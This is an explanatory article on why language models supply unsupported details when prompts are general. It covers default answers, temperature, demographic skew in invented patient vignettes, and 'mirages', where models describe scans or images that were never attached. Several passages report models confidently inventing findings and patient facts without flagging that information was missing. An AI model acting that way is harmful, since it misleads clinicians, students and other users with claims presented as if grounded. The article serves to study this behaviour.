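# Fluent but unsupported completions: why language models invent details when the prompt is general

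## What a general prompt is and what counts as unsupported

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. Many prompts are vague. A user might type "Describe a patient with sarcoidosis" (an inflammatory disease that mostly affects the lungs and lymph nodes), or ask "What does this scan show?" and forget to attach the scan. The model usually produces a fluent paragraph with details that nothing in the prompt supports, such as an age, a job, a six-week cough or a nodule in the right lung. Researchers tend to call such details "hallucinations", but that word has several competing definitions, and most of them come from tasks in which the model could misstate a document or a fact.

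### How a completion comes about

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a step called sampling, the software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out that factual accuracy is at best a by-product of predicting tokens well, not the direct goal of this procedure.

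Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more varied when high and more repetitive when low. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model is about to generate the patient's age and gives 45 a probability of 60%, 38 a probability of 30% and 62 a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) links higher temperatures to more hallucination, because the model samples improbable tokens more often. That makes sense for a question with one right answer, but for the age of an unknown patient, a low temperature only makes the model return 45 more often.

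Training has two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Huang, Yu and colleagues call base models "completion machines". Given the sarcoidosis prompt, a base model might well continue with another exam question, since exam questions come in lists. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses. Then they usually collect human rankings of responses, train a second model to predict those rankings, and adjust the assistant to favour responses that score well.

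### General and specific prompts

A general prompt names a kind of thing or situation without including any of the facts that would determine the details of a correct answer, while a specific prompt includes those facts or points to them.

*A guide to prompt design* (Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues, 2025), written for people who train health workers with simulated patients, gives a general and a specific prompt about headaches. The general prompt was for the history of someone presenting with a headache. ChatGPT 3.5 replied with a "fictional history" that included a name, age, occupation, physical examination and treatment plan. Gemini listed types of headache, and Claude listed the questions a doctor should ask. The specific prompt was for a script for an actor playing a 30-year-old man who has had a headache for four hours. All three models wrote the man's lines, and none had to make up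 his age. But the prompt still didn't specify where his head hurt. ChatGPT gave him a dull ache on the right side of his head, Gemini a throbbing pain in the centre of his forehead, and Claude a throbbing pain above and behind the right eye, rated 7 out of 10.

A prompt is general or specific with respect to some question, so the same prompt can be specific about age and general about pain. In this example, the site of the pain is a missing fact, meaning a fact that the answer depends on but the prompt leaves out. A default detail is what a model tends to supply in place of a missing fact. Identifying one takes repeated runs, since a model could answer "right side" once by chance.

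A shorter pair of prompts relies on common sense. "My neighbour has a pet bird. Can it fly?" is general, and "My neighbour has a pet ostrich. Can it fly?" is specific. "Yes" is a good bet for the unspecified bird. Even a perfectly calibrated model could give that answer. The probabilities such a model gives to its answers match how often they are right, so 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. It would be right about most neighbours' birds but would still have no information about this particular one.

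### Five ways a prompt can fall short

A prompt can be generic, omit a fact the answer needs, allow two readings, assume something false, or refer to a missing attachment. It is useful to distinguish these problems mainly because their repairs differ.

The sarcoidosis prompt is generic. It isn't about a particular patient, thousands of different answers would be acceptable, and a clarifying question helps only if the user does have a patient in mind.

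Omission is different because a right answer exists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer is 60 mg for a 12 kg dog and 20 mg for a 4 kg dog, but the owner has not mentioned the weight. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of problem formally. A problem has a set of variables, rules that connect them, some known values, and a target variable. The target is known if every way of filling in the remaining variables, consistent with the rules and the known values, gives the same target. Otherwise the problem is underspecified, and its degree k is the smallest number of further variables that would settle the target in every case. The dog problem has k = 1. If the target is an animal that can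 swim, and the candidates are shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle, then k = 3, because settling every case requires knowing whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. A generic prompt does not fit the definition because it has no target. The paper also describes how a model can still answer an underspecified question confidently, by "silently assigning presumptive values to variables it never queried".

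A prompt with two readings leaves open which question the user means. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) cites a question about when the Giants last went to the playoffs, which could concern the American football team or the baseball team. Ambiguity seems harder to notice than Huang, Zhang and colleagues suggest. They argue that it tends to be noticeable because both readings are present in the request, while an omission leaves no trace. But the question in the 2026 paper's title comes from a standard test set whose answer key gives only Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City, which is defensible if "championship" means the Championship, the second tier of English football.

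Papers define "underspecified" differently. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle use it for questions that omit information, have more than one reading, or rely on a vague standard ("the best smartwatches"). By that broad definition, they find that between 16% and 53% of the questions in four widely used test sets are underspecified. These shares are rough, because their automatic classifier matched expert labels only 77% of the time. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, uses the word only for requests that lack critical information, as do Huang, Zhang and colleagues.

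When a prompt contains a false premise, the reply should correct it, and adding more detail to the prompt will not help. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A good reply points out that leopards don't have wings.

A prompt can also be general because an attachment is missing. The user believes the prompt is specific, since it points to a scan that holds all the facts, but the upload failed and the model receives only the question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call a confident description of an image that was never there a mirage. They distinguish this from a hallucination, though that distinction is open to dispute. Anthropic calls content invented from missing inputs an "input hallucination", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's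 tests on the model Claude Mythos Preview.

None of the five forces a model to invent details. It can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the information is insufficient. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers as abstention. The model can also answer under an assumption that it states. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorted the replies of deep research agents (systems that search the web and write up what they find) to underspecified queries. Every agent in the study most often gave a plain answer with no sign that anything was missing.

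### False and unsupported

A claim is unsupported if nothing in the prompt, a supplied source, or established knowledge backs it, even if it happens to be true. Suppose a user pastes in a triage note that reads "woman, 52, headache" and asks for a description of the patient.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "She is 52." The note is correct. | "She is 52." The nurse mistyped 25. |
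| **Unsupported** | "The pain is on the right side." It is. | "The pain is on the right side." It is on the left. |

Both cells in a row contain the same sentence. Anyone who has the note and the completion can tell which row a claim belongs in, but choosing the column requires information about the woman herself.

Published examples show that a claim can be unsupported but true, or supported but false. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had systems summarise a news article about the race for London mayor that never gave the year of the election. One system correctly added "2016". The article alone does not support the year, but general knowledge of British politics does, so calling a claim "unsupported" means little without saying which sources count as support. Over 90% of the additions that the study's annotators found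 were wrong, though the systems tested are now long obsolete. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a supported but false claim. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The right answer was Paris, but Tokyo is consistent with the model's training data.

The sarcoidosis prompt falls outside the table. If no patient exists, "she is 34" is neither true nor false of anyone.

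### Where the standard categories fit badly

Maynez and colleagues proposed the older pair of categories, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the source, as when one system labeled Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material the source lacks, such as the first name Nigel for Zac Goldsmith. Huang, Yu and colleagues proposed another pair for general-purpose assistants. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the model's own earlier steps. Cossio notes that the intrinsic and faithfulness categories overlap heavily and that the field has no unified framework.

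Bang and colleagues kept the words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed what a model's output is compared against. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. They treat factuality separately because judging it requires an outside authority on what is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction.

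A typical completion of the sarcoidosis prompt describes a 34-year-old woman with a dry cough and swollen lymph nodes in her chest. It contradicts nothing in the prompt, so it is not intrinsic. It is extrinsic in the older sense, but so is nearly everything else a model could write in reply. Maynez and colleagues themselves remark that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". In the newer sense, the completion is not extrinsic, because it agrees very well with the training data. This is troubling because the more typical an invented detail is, the more easily it passes this test. If the user had a real patient in mind, a typical detail is also the hardest to notice.

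Two examples in the survey by Huang, Yu and colleagues are default details. In one, a news item mentions a Dr. Kim, and the model's summary has "Dr. Kim from South Korea". In the other, a model makes a nurse female when the user has not mentioned gender. The survey classes this as an inconsistency with the context, but the context contains nothing about gender for the completion to contradict.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to handling this. It requires an evaluator to name a reference world (a document, a database, the real world) and mark each claim true, false or unknown against it. A completion counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count, so the invented woman with sarcoidosis is not a hallucination, which seems right. But "give her 50 mg", with the dog's weight missing, is also unknown,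 and it seems wrong to exclude it. For the absent scan, the result depends on the reference world chosen. "The scan shows a nodule" is false against the record of the conversation, because there is no scan, but unknown against the patient's lungs. For general prompts it is therefore safer to use "hallucination" broadly, for fluent output that is false or unsupported, and to state which of the two applies.

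### When the user wants invention

Many unsupported claims are welcome, such as the invented details in a short story. A teacher who requests a vignette, a short written description of a patient for teaching or testing, wants the model to make up an age and an occupation. Maaz and colleagues recommend models for this work in exam stations and actors' scripts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) acknowledges that even in summaries, factually correct additions could improve the results.

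A model asked to invent a patient can make up the patient's details, but not facts about the disease. Huang, Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited metabolic disorder, to the haemoglobin gene, when the cause is mutations in a gene called PAH. That error is still false in a fictional vignette, and a student may learn it. The model must also stay consistent with fictional details that have already been stated. Liu and colleagues describe a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then replies that he has no real address, which is true of the real world but wrong for the passage. Similarly, if a vignette says a man's headache began four hours ago, it cannot later say that the headache kept him awake all week.

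Default details become harmful when they repeat across many cases. One vignette about a woman in her thirties is fine, but a class that reads fifty of them will learn that sarcoidosis is a disease of women in their thirties. Maaz and colleagues insist on human review for bias as well as accuracy, but a reviewer who reads one case at a time would miss this pattern. Labels that mark a case as invented can also get lost. ChatGPT's headache history included the word "fictional" only in its opening line, so anyone who copied the rest into another document would have had what looked like an ordinary patient record.

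## How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

Default details follow from a basic rule of probability. Let x be the prompt, y the completion and z the missing fact. If the prompt is "The patient was given an antibiotic for", z is the infection. The probability that the patient has a particular infection and that the text continues in a particular way is the probability of the infection given the prompt, times the probability of the continuation given both. Only one value of z can hold, so adding these products up over every possible infection gives the probability of the continuation:

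p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The factor p(y | x, z) describes how the text would continue if the fact were there. p(z | x) is the probability the model assigns to each possible value of the fact before it has any evidence about the case. When the prompt is specific, p(z | x) is close to 1 for a single value of z, and the sum shrinks to one term. When the prompt is general, p(z | x) is spread over many values. If the completion has to name an infection anyway, the model can only use p(z | x) to choose one.

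The formula doesn't imply that the model computes a list of infections and picks one. It describes the resulting probabilities, whatever machinery produces them.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same sum, but the hidden variable is what the user wants. They argue that when a user omits a constraint, the information is absent from the text, so a larger model cannot recover it and will answer for an "average user". This seems right for a fact like a dog's weight, but it is less convincing for conventions, where the average user is a good guide. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that models met an unstated requirement, such as opening with a summary, with more than 98% accuracy in 41.1% of cases, and that o3-mini, a reasoning model, guessed more of these requirements than Llama 3.3 70B did. But the guesses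 changed with the wording of the prompt and with model updates.

The expectation p(z | x) comes from training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) tracked models as they learned the attributes of many individuals. The models first learned how often each value occurred in the population, and only later which value belonged to which individual. Between these stages, a model asked about one person could do little better than draw from the population. A model asked about an unnamed patient is in a similar position even after training, because it has no name to link to facts about that patient.

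### One antibiotic, four answers

Suppose that, given the antibiotic prompt, a model produces the probabilities in the first column below. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the columns may not total 100% because of rounding.

| Infection | Prompt alone | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | "Painful urination" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | 35% | 45% | 30% | 89% |
| Pneumonia | 30% | 33% | 28% | 3% |
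| Skin infection | 20% | 15% | 23% | 2% |
| Other | 15% | 8% | 20% | 6% |

Suppose also that real patients have these infections in the same proportions, although what is common in text need not be common in the world. A model that always takes the top answer writes "a urinary infection" every time and is right in 35% of cases. A model that samples is right less often. It writes "urinary infection" 35% of the time, and that matches the patient 35% of the time, which contributes 0.35² = 0.1225. Adding the squares for the other three rows gives 0.275, so sampling is right in 27.5% of cases. (This counts "other" as one answer. Splitting it into many rare infections would bring the figure closer to 25%.)

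Both models' answers are unsupported every time, even when they are right. The probabilities behind the answers are perfectly calibrated, but the completion leaves out the 35% and simply states that the patient had a urinary infection.

Temperature changes how often the model gives each answer, but it adds no evidence about which answer is right. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales, so the top answer's probability rises to 0.1225 / 0.275, or about 0.45. Sampled answers are then right 29.5% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always writes "urinary infection" and accuracy approaches 35%, the highest it can reach by changing the temperature.

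### What an added fact does

Now suppose the prompt mentions painful urination. By Bayes' rule, each infection's new probability is proportional to its old one times the probability of seeing that symptom with that infection. Say painful urination occurs in 60% of urinary infections, 2% of pneumonias, 2% of skin infections and 10% of the rest. The products are then 0.21, 0.006, 0.004 and 0.015, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column of the table. "Urinary infection" rises from 35% to 89%, so a model that always takes the top answer would be right in 89% of these cases.

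The answer now also has support, because the prompt and ordinary medical knowledge together make it likely, but it's still an inference. A prompt that named the infection would settle it. With either prompt, the model would still have to fill in the patient's age from its expectations.

Adding a fact to the prompt doesn't always change the model's output distribution as it should. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un, answering much as if the word "singer" were absent. An earlier paper by the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), expresses this as p(y | AB) ≈ p(y | A), where A and B are two conditions in the prompt and A dominates. When asked for outstanding male nurses, the open model OLMo listed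 several footballers and a woman.

The 2025 paper tested when this happens by training models from scratch on artificial data in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as a competing one. The rate of wrong answers rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. It also rose when the distinguishing words were a smaller part of the prompt, and when the model was larger. The models had at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards, so the trend with size may not hold for today's largest models. Still, the finding suggests that adding one unusual detail to a general prompt may not fix it. If the prompt says that the patient's urine tests were clear, a model may still write "urinary infection" because the rest of the sentence closely resembles the usual case.

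### Why the grammar survives

Invented details are usually grammatical, and the formula helps explain why. Whatever the infection is, the words after "for" will almost certainly be a noun phrase. The probability of a noun phrase is therefore close to 1 for every value of z, and so is the weighted average. This means the model can write a grammatical sentence even when the prompt doesn't name the infection. But the name itself is different for each value of z, so the probability is divided among four names.

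Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace errors to classification. They argue that if a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in training will lead it to produce some of the incorrect ones. A model can learn that "The patient was given an antibiotic for because" is ungrammatical, since millions of sentences show what follows "for", but it cannot learn from any amount of text whether the antibiotic was for pneumonia or for a skin infection when the patient has no name and no record.

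Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether the prompt supports a detail. A person who doesn't know what a patient was treated for will often hesitate or trail off, and listeners notice. A model's completion would be equally grammatical whether p(z | x) were 0.35 or 0.99.

### How strong real defaults are

In many real cases, the model's completions are less spread out than in the antibiotic example. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) came across a default answer while studying introspection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They altered the internal activity of two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, to push each towards some concept. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought" and what the thought was about. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time.

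A model's default answer depends on the exact wording of a prompt as much as on its subject. When asked to "Name a word", the unaltered Qwen model gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The probability fell to 68% for "Say a word, any word", 35% for "Name a noun, any noun", and only 2.4% for "Pick a random word". To a person these requests are nearly the same, and none of them gives a reason to prefer "apple".

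Llama's defaults were far weaker. For "Name a word", it gave "apple" 0.01%, and its most likely first token was "Cloud", at 18%. But it did have strong defaults for fruit. For "Name a fruit", it put 86% on the single token "P", presumably the start of a fruit's name, and for "A fruit:" it put 88.5% on "apple". These results can mislead because the method records only the first token. For example, Qwen's top token for "Pick a random word" was "But", which could be the start of "butterfly".

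A much larger survey shows that such defaults are common and that many models share them. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, put 96 one-word requests to 105 models, eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1. For "Name a tree", 95% of all answers were "oak". For "Pick a word", 46% were "serendipity". In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. Answers were much more evenly spread in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

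People have defaults too, but weaker ones. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with older data from American undergraduates, who had listed as many examples as they could. The comparison used only each student's first answer, which was "oak" for 31% of them. The top answer averaged 36% among the students and 69% among the models. This wasn't a matched experiment, and the students were a narrow group. They were more uniform than the models on one question. When asked for a country, 66% named the United States, which the models almost never did.

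p(z | x) reflects what tends to follow this kind of request, rather than just how common each word is, and post-training narrows it further. "Serendipity" was a favourite even though it is a rare word, and the models' favourite had the highest word frequency of the answers they gave in only 14 of the 96 categories. If the models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged a 12% share, but its actual share was 63%.

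Asking a model for something less typical mostly produces another default answer. In an earlier round, 44 models answered "Name an unusual fruit" with durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%. A teacher who asks for "an unusual patient with sarcoidosis" may well get the same patient as other teachers who ask for one.

Users also can't count on temperature to widen or narrow the range of answers, because the setting has its expected effect only where the service applies it. When Parikh repeated the survey at a requested temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, gave answers as varied as before.

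Longer answers are harder to compare, and researchers disagree about how uniform they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts and also resemble one another. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers seemed to fall into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each answer compared time to. Some of the 750 answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. These results suggest one strong default and many less common alternatives.

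Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so 80% is not a typical figure. They questioned the similarity scores behind the original claim, because between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above the level the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. Exact matching of single words, as in Parikh's survey, avoids this problem but can't measure anything longer than a word.

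When a prompt asks for a tree or a metaphor, no fact is missing, so a strong default does little harm. A default can do more harm in code, because the user usually wants one particular behaviour. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, used 378 short programming problems from a standard test set, with one or more requirements removed from each description. They had each of three models write ten programs per problem, then ran the programs to compare their behaviour. All ten behaved identically in 66% of the problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for GPT-4.1-mini and 50% for Qwen3-32B.

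For ten independent samples to agree even half the time, the model's most likely reading of a problem needs a probability of about 93% (0.93^10 ≈ 0.5), far above the 35% in the antibiotic example. The most likely reading was also often wrong. When the requirement was missing, at least one of Claude's ten programs passed the original tests in only 46% of problems, compared with 84% when the description was complete. A user who gets the same answer from several runs of a vague prompt may take the agreement as confirmation, but it shows only that the model has a strong default.

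### How invented details build on each other

A vignette usually contains many invented details, so the description as a whole can be very unlikely to be right even when each detail is probably right. Suppose a model describes a real patient it knows nothing about and supplies five independent details, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With ten such details, it falls to about 0.6%.

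Details in a medical history are rarely independent, though. If all five were always right or wrong together, they would all be right 60% of the time and all wrong the other 40%. Dependence can therefore make a fully correct description more likely, but it also makes incorrect descriptions more consistent, so a reader is less likely to notice a mistake.

Later details depend on earlier ones because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the model writes that a patient was given an antibiotic for a urinary infection, then names the drug in the next sentence. One candidate is nitrofurantoin, which doctors use almost only for urinary infections. If the model had a 35% chance of choosing a urinary infection, and would name nitrofurantoin in half of those cases and never otherwise, the drug's probability was 17.5% before the infection was chosen and 50% afterward. The invented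 infection changes the distribution just as a stated symptom would, although it provides no evidence about the patient. The model may go on to describe the patient's recovery from an illness that it picked at random.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how errors follow one another in long factual answers. A second model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers by Qwen3-8B that contained both kinds, the next claim was unsupported 50% of the time after an unsupported claim and 29% of the time after a supported one. In the smallest model of the family, the figures were 80% and 74%. The larger model made fewer errors overall, but its error rate varied more with whether the previous claim was supported.

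Chakrabarti also tracked the model's uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty jumped at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half in less than one token. The model's disagreement with a larger reference model lasted several tokens longer. The antibiotic example shows why this might happen. Many other words could have appeared in place of "urinary", but once that word is there, "infection" is easy to predict, so uncertainty falls even though the unsupported claim stays in the text.

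These figures don't prove that one error causes the next. A model may make two errors in a row because it has little reliable knowledge of that part of the topic. Looking only at answers with both kinds of claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chakrabarti therefore used the larger model to steer token choices after an error, which cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The method was designed to leave the average gap between the two models unchanged, but the larger model's probabilities determined which tokens to discourage, so some of the gain may come from its better knowledge.

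A more direct test found almost no effect. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, then falsified the first sentence, in one case by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the text after the first sentence was, if anything, slightly more accurate overall. Accuracy did fall as biographies got longer, from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it has learned well.

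The two results are less contradictory than they look. A wrong birthday has little bearing on which films Harrison Ford made, and GPT-4o has plenty of stored facts about him to draw on. A model has no such facts about the patient in a general prompt, so it has nothing to correct the urinary infection with once that is in the text. A drug or a symptom also depends on the infection far more than a filmography depends on a birthday. I expect errors to carry forward more strongly with the patient, but neither study tested this.

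The same thing happens across the turns of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared simulated users who revealed a task piece by piece with users who gave the full task in one message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. The models often filled the gaps with early assumptions, attempted a final answer too soon, and then relied on that answer even as more information came in. Liu, Zhu and colleagues see the early assumptions as a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness, and they blame the mismatch between what users type and what they mean. On either account, the earlier text still influences the model's answer after a new fact arrives. If the user's next message mentions that the patient had been coughing for a week, that is good evidence for pneumonia, but the conversation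 already contains a urinary infection and a course of nitrofurantoin.

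## Clinical prompts that contain no facts about a patient

The probabilities in the antibiotic example were made up, but medicine is a good field for measuring real ones. Epidemiologists have counted how often many diseases occur in men, in women and in different ethnic groups. Researchers can therefore send a prompt like "Describe a patient with sarcoidosis" a thousand times and compare the invented patients with those counts. They can also ask a model about a scan without including the scan, so that any finding in the reply is invented.

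### Invented patients

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on GPT-4 that later studies have mostly copied, reported in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They chose 18 diagnoses and wrote ten prompts asking for a short description of a patient, in styles such as a case report or a one-line summary. They ran each prompt 100 times per diagnosis, for 1,000 descriptions of each, and compared the patients' race and gender with published US figures.

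Of the 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis that GPT-4 described, 966 were Black, 835 were female and 810 were both. Sarcoidosis is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the differences. Where it specified a gender, women made up 97% of the patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis, two other diseases that affect more women than men.

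The prompts explicitly asked for demographic details because doctors normally include them when presenting a case. It was therefore correct for GPT-4's output to include an invented race and gender, and the fault is in how often each race and gender appeared across the vignettes, not in any single vignette. At these rates, a teacher who asked for ten sarcoidosis vignettes would have about a 71% chance of getting ten Black patients (0.966^10 ≈ 0.71).

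When a prompt asks for one patient with rheumatoid arthritis, a model could reasonably write about a woman every time, because the most typical patient is a woman. The mistake would then lie in treating a thousand such descriptions as a sample of patients. But this reasoning doesn't justify GPT-4's responses for COVID-19 and colon cancer, which men and women get about equally often. For both diseases, it wrote about men substantially more often than women.

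Other studies have also found that models default to male patients. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, 901 of GPT-4's 1,000 heart failure patients were men, compared with about half of real ones. Its successor, GPT-4o, did somewhat better, but it still over-represented men in 11 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by 19 percentage points on average, and over-represented women in the other four. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* compared simulated British patients with the census, in which 49% of people are male. GPT-3.5's patients were 64.7% male, and those of a later GPT-4 model were 92.8% male. Patients are not a random sample of residents, but that could hardly explain a cohort that is 93% male. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models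 also favoured men, along with members of the Han majority and people with more education and higher incomes. One of them, Ernie, made 79.2% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42.4% in national data.

### Why instructions did not fix the distribution

Zack and colleagues found that adding to the prompt that the user was a medical educator in the United States made little difference, which suggests that an American setting was already the default. Naming Canada or Norway produced many more White patients for most diseases, even though, as they point out, Canada's population is more racially diverse than that of the US. Sarcoidosis patients stayed disproportionately Black and hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian whichever country the prompt named.

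Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group had no substantial effect, and varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed little. Asking it to avoid bias produced more women and more Black patients than the real figures across all the diseases.

The prevalence instruction is hard to follow one patient at a time, because each request produces a single vignette and the model has no record of the other 999. A model that has learned that 60% of patients with some disease are women would still produce only women if it gave the most likely answer each time, as with the urinary infection.

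Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, found this problem in five newer models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3). They gave each model standing instructions to follow real US distributions and avoid stereotypes, then had it write 100 cases for each of ten diseases. The racial mix differed significantly from the real one for every model and every disease. GPT-4.1 came closest overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest off.

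A teacher can avoid the problem by drawing each patient's race and gender at random from prevalence tables and stating them in the prompt.

### Reasoning models and partly specified patients

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to recall the real figures. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment with two of these models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It used the same 18 diseases, specified a US population, and collected 36,000 vignettes. The GPT-4 column below comes from the earlier study, so small differences mean little.

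| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over-representation of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Diseases more than 20 points off for at least one racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Diseases more than 20 points off for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The reasoning may even have made matters worse. Docking and colleagues read 20 samples of DeepSeek-R1's intermediate steps and found that the model would note that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, then choose a patient from that group, without mentioning any figures. If a model chooses a woman every time because a disease is more common in women, it exaggerates the difference, even if it is right that women get the disease more often. However, 20 samples is a small number, and the steps a model writes out do not necessarily determine its answer.

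The wording of the vignettes varied widely. A typical pair shared only about 35% of their combined vocabulary, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates. A teacher skimming a batch could easily miss how similar the patients were.

The models in these two repeats all date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The pattern also appears outside large commercial systems. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used the same ten prompts to look for the internal activations that encode a patient's gender, and found that the open model OLMo-7B produced too many women with sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis.

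Stating some facts about a patient can change which other details a model fills in. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to write mental-health records from 12,960 patient profiles. The profiles covered every combination of a list of ages, ethnicities, diagnoses and other features, so each White British patient had Afro-Caribbean counterparts who were otherwise identical. None of the profiles mentioned recreational drugs. Llama's records mentioned marijuana 25 times for the White British patients and 1,189 times across two Afro-Caribbean versions of those patients, or about 24 times as often per version. Mistral's records mentioned it 26 and 77 times, or only about one and a half times as often per version.

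Even Llama's Afro-Caribbean records contained fewer than four mentions per hundred documents, so a psychiatrist who checked ten of them would probably have found nothing wrong. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) describes the same difficulty in 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from four models. The models rarely produced a clinically impossible patient, but the populations they produced did not resemble any real one. The patient's demographics accounted for 70.3 percentage points of the variation between groups of responses, while the choice of model alone accounted for 1.5. The models differed, however, in how they responded to particular demographics.

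### Descriptions of images that were never attached

A teacher who asks for a vignette wants invented details, but someone who asks about a scan that was not attached does not, so the model should reply that it received no scan.

To find out how often models do this, Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, sent without any image. The questions are split evenly across 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to licence plates and floor plans. GPT-5 judged each reply, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

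The replies were often very detailed. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a standard radiology report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, both citing the features a textbook would list. Gemini 3 Pro reported ninety-eight people in a crowd.

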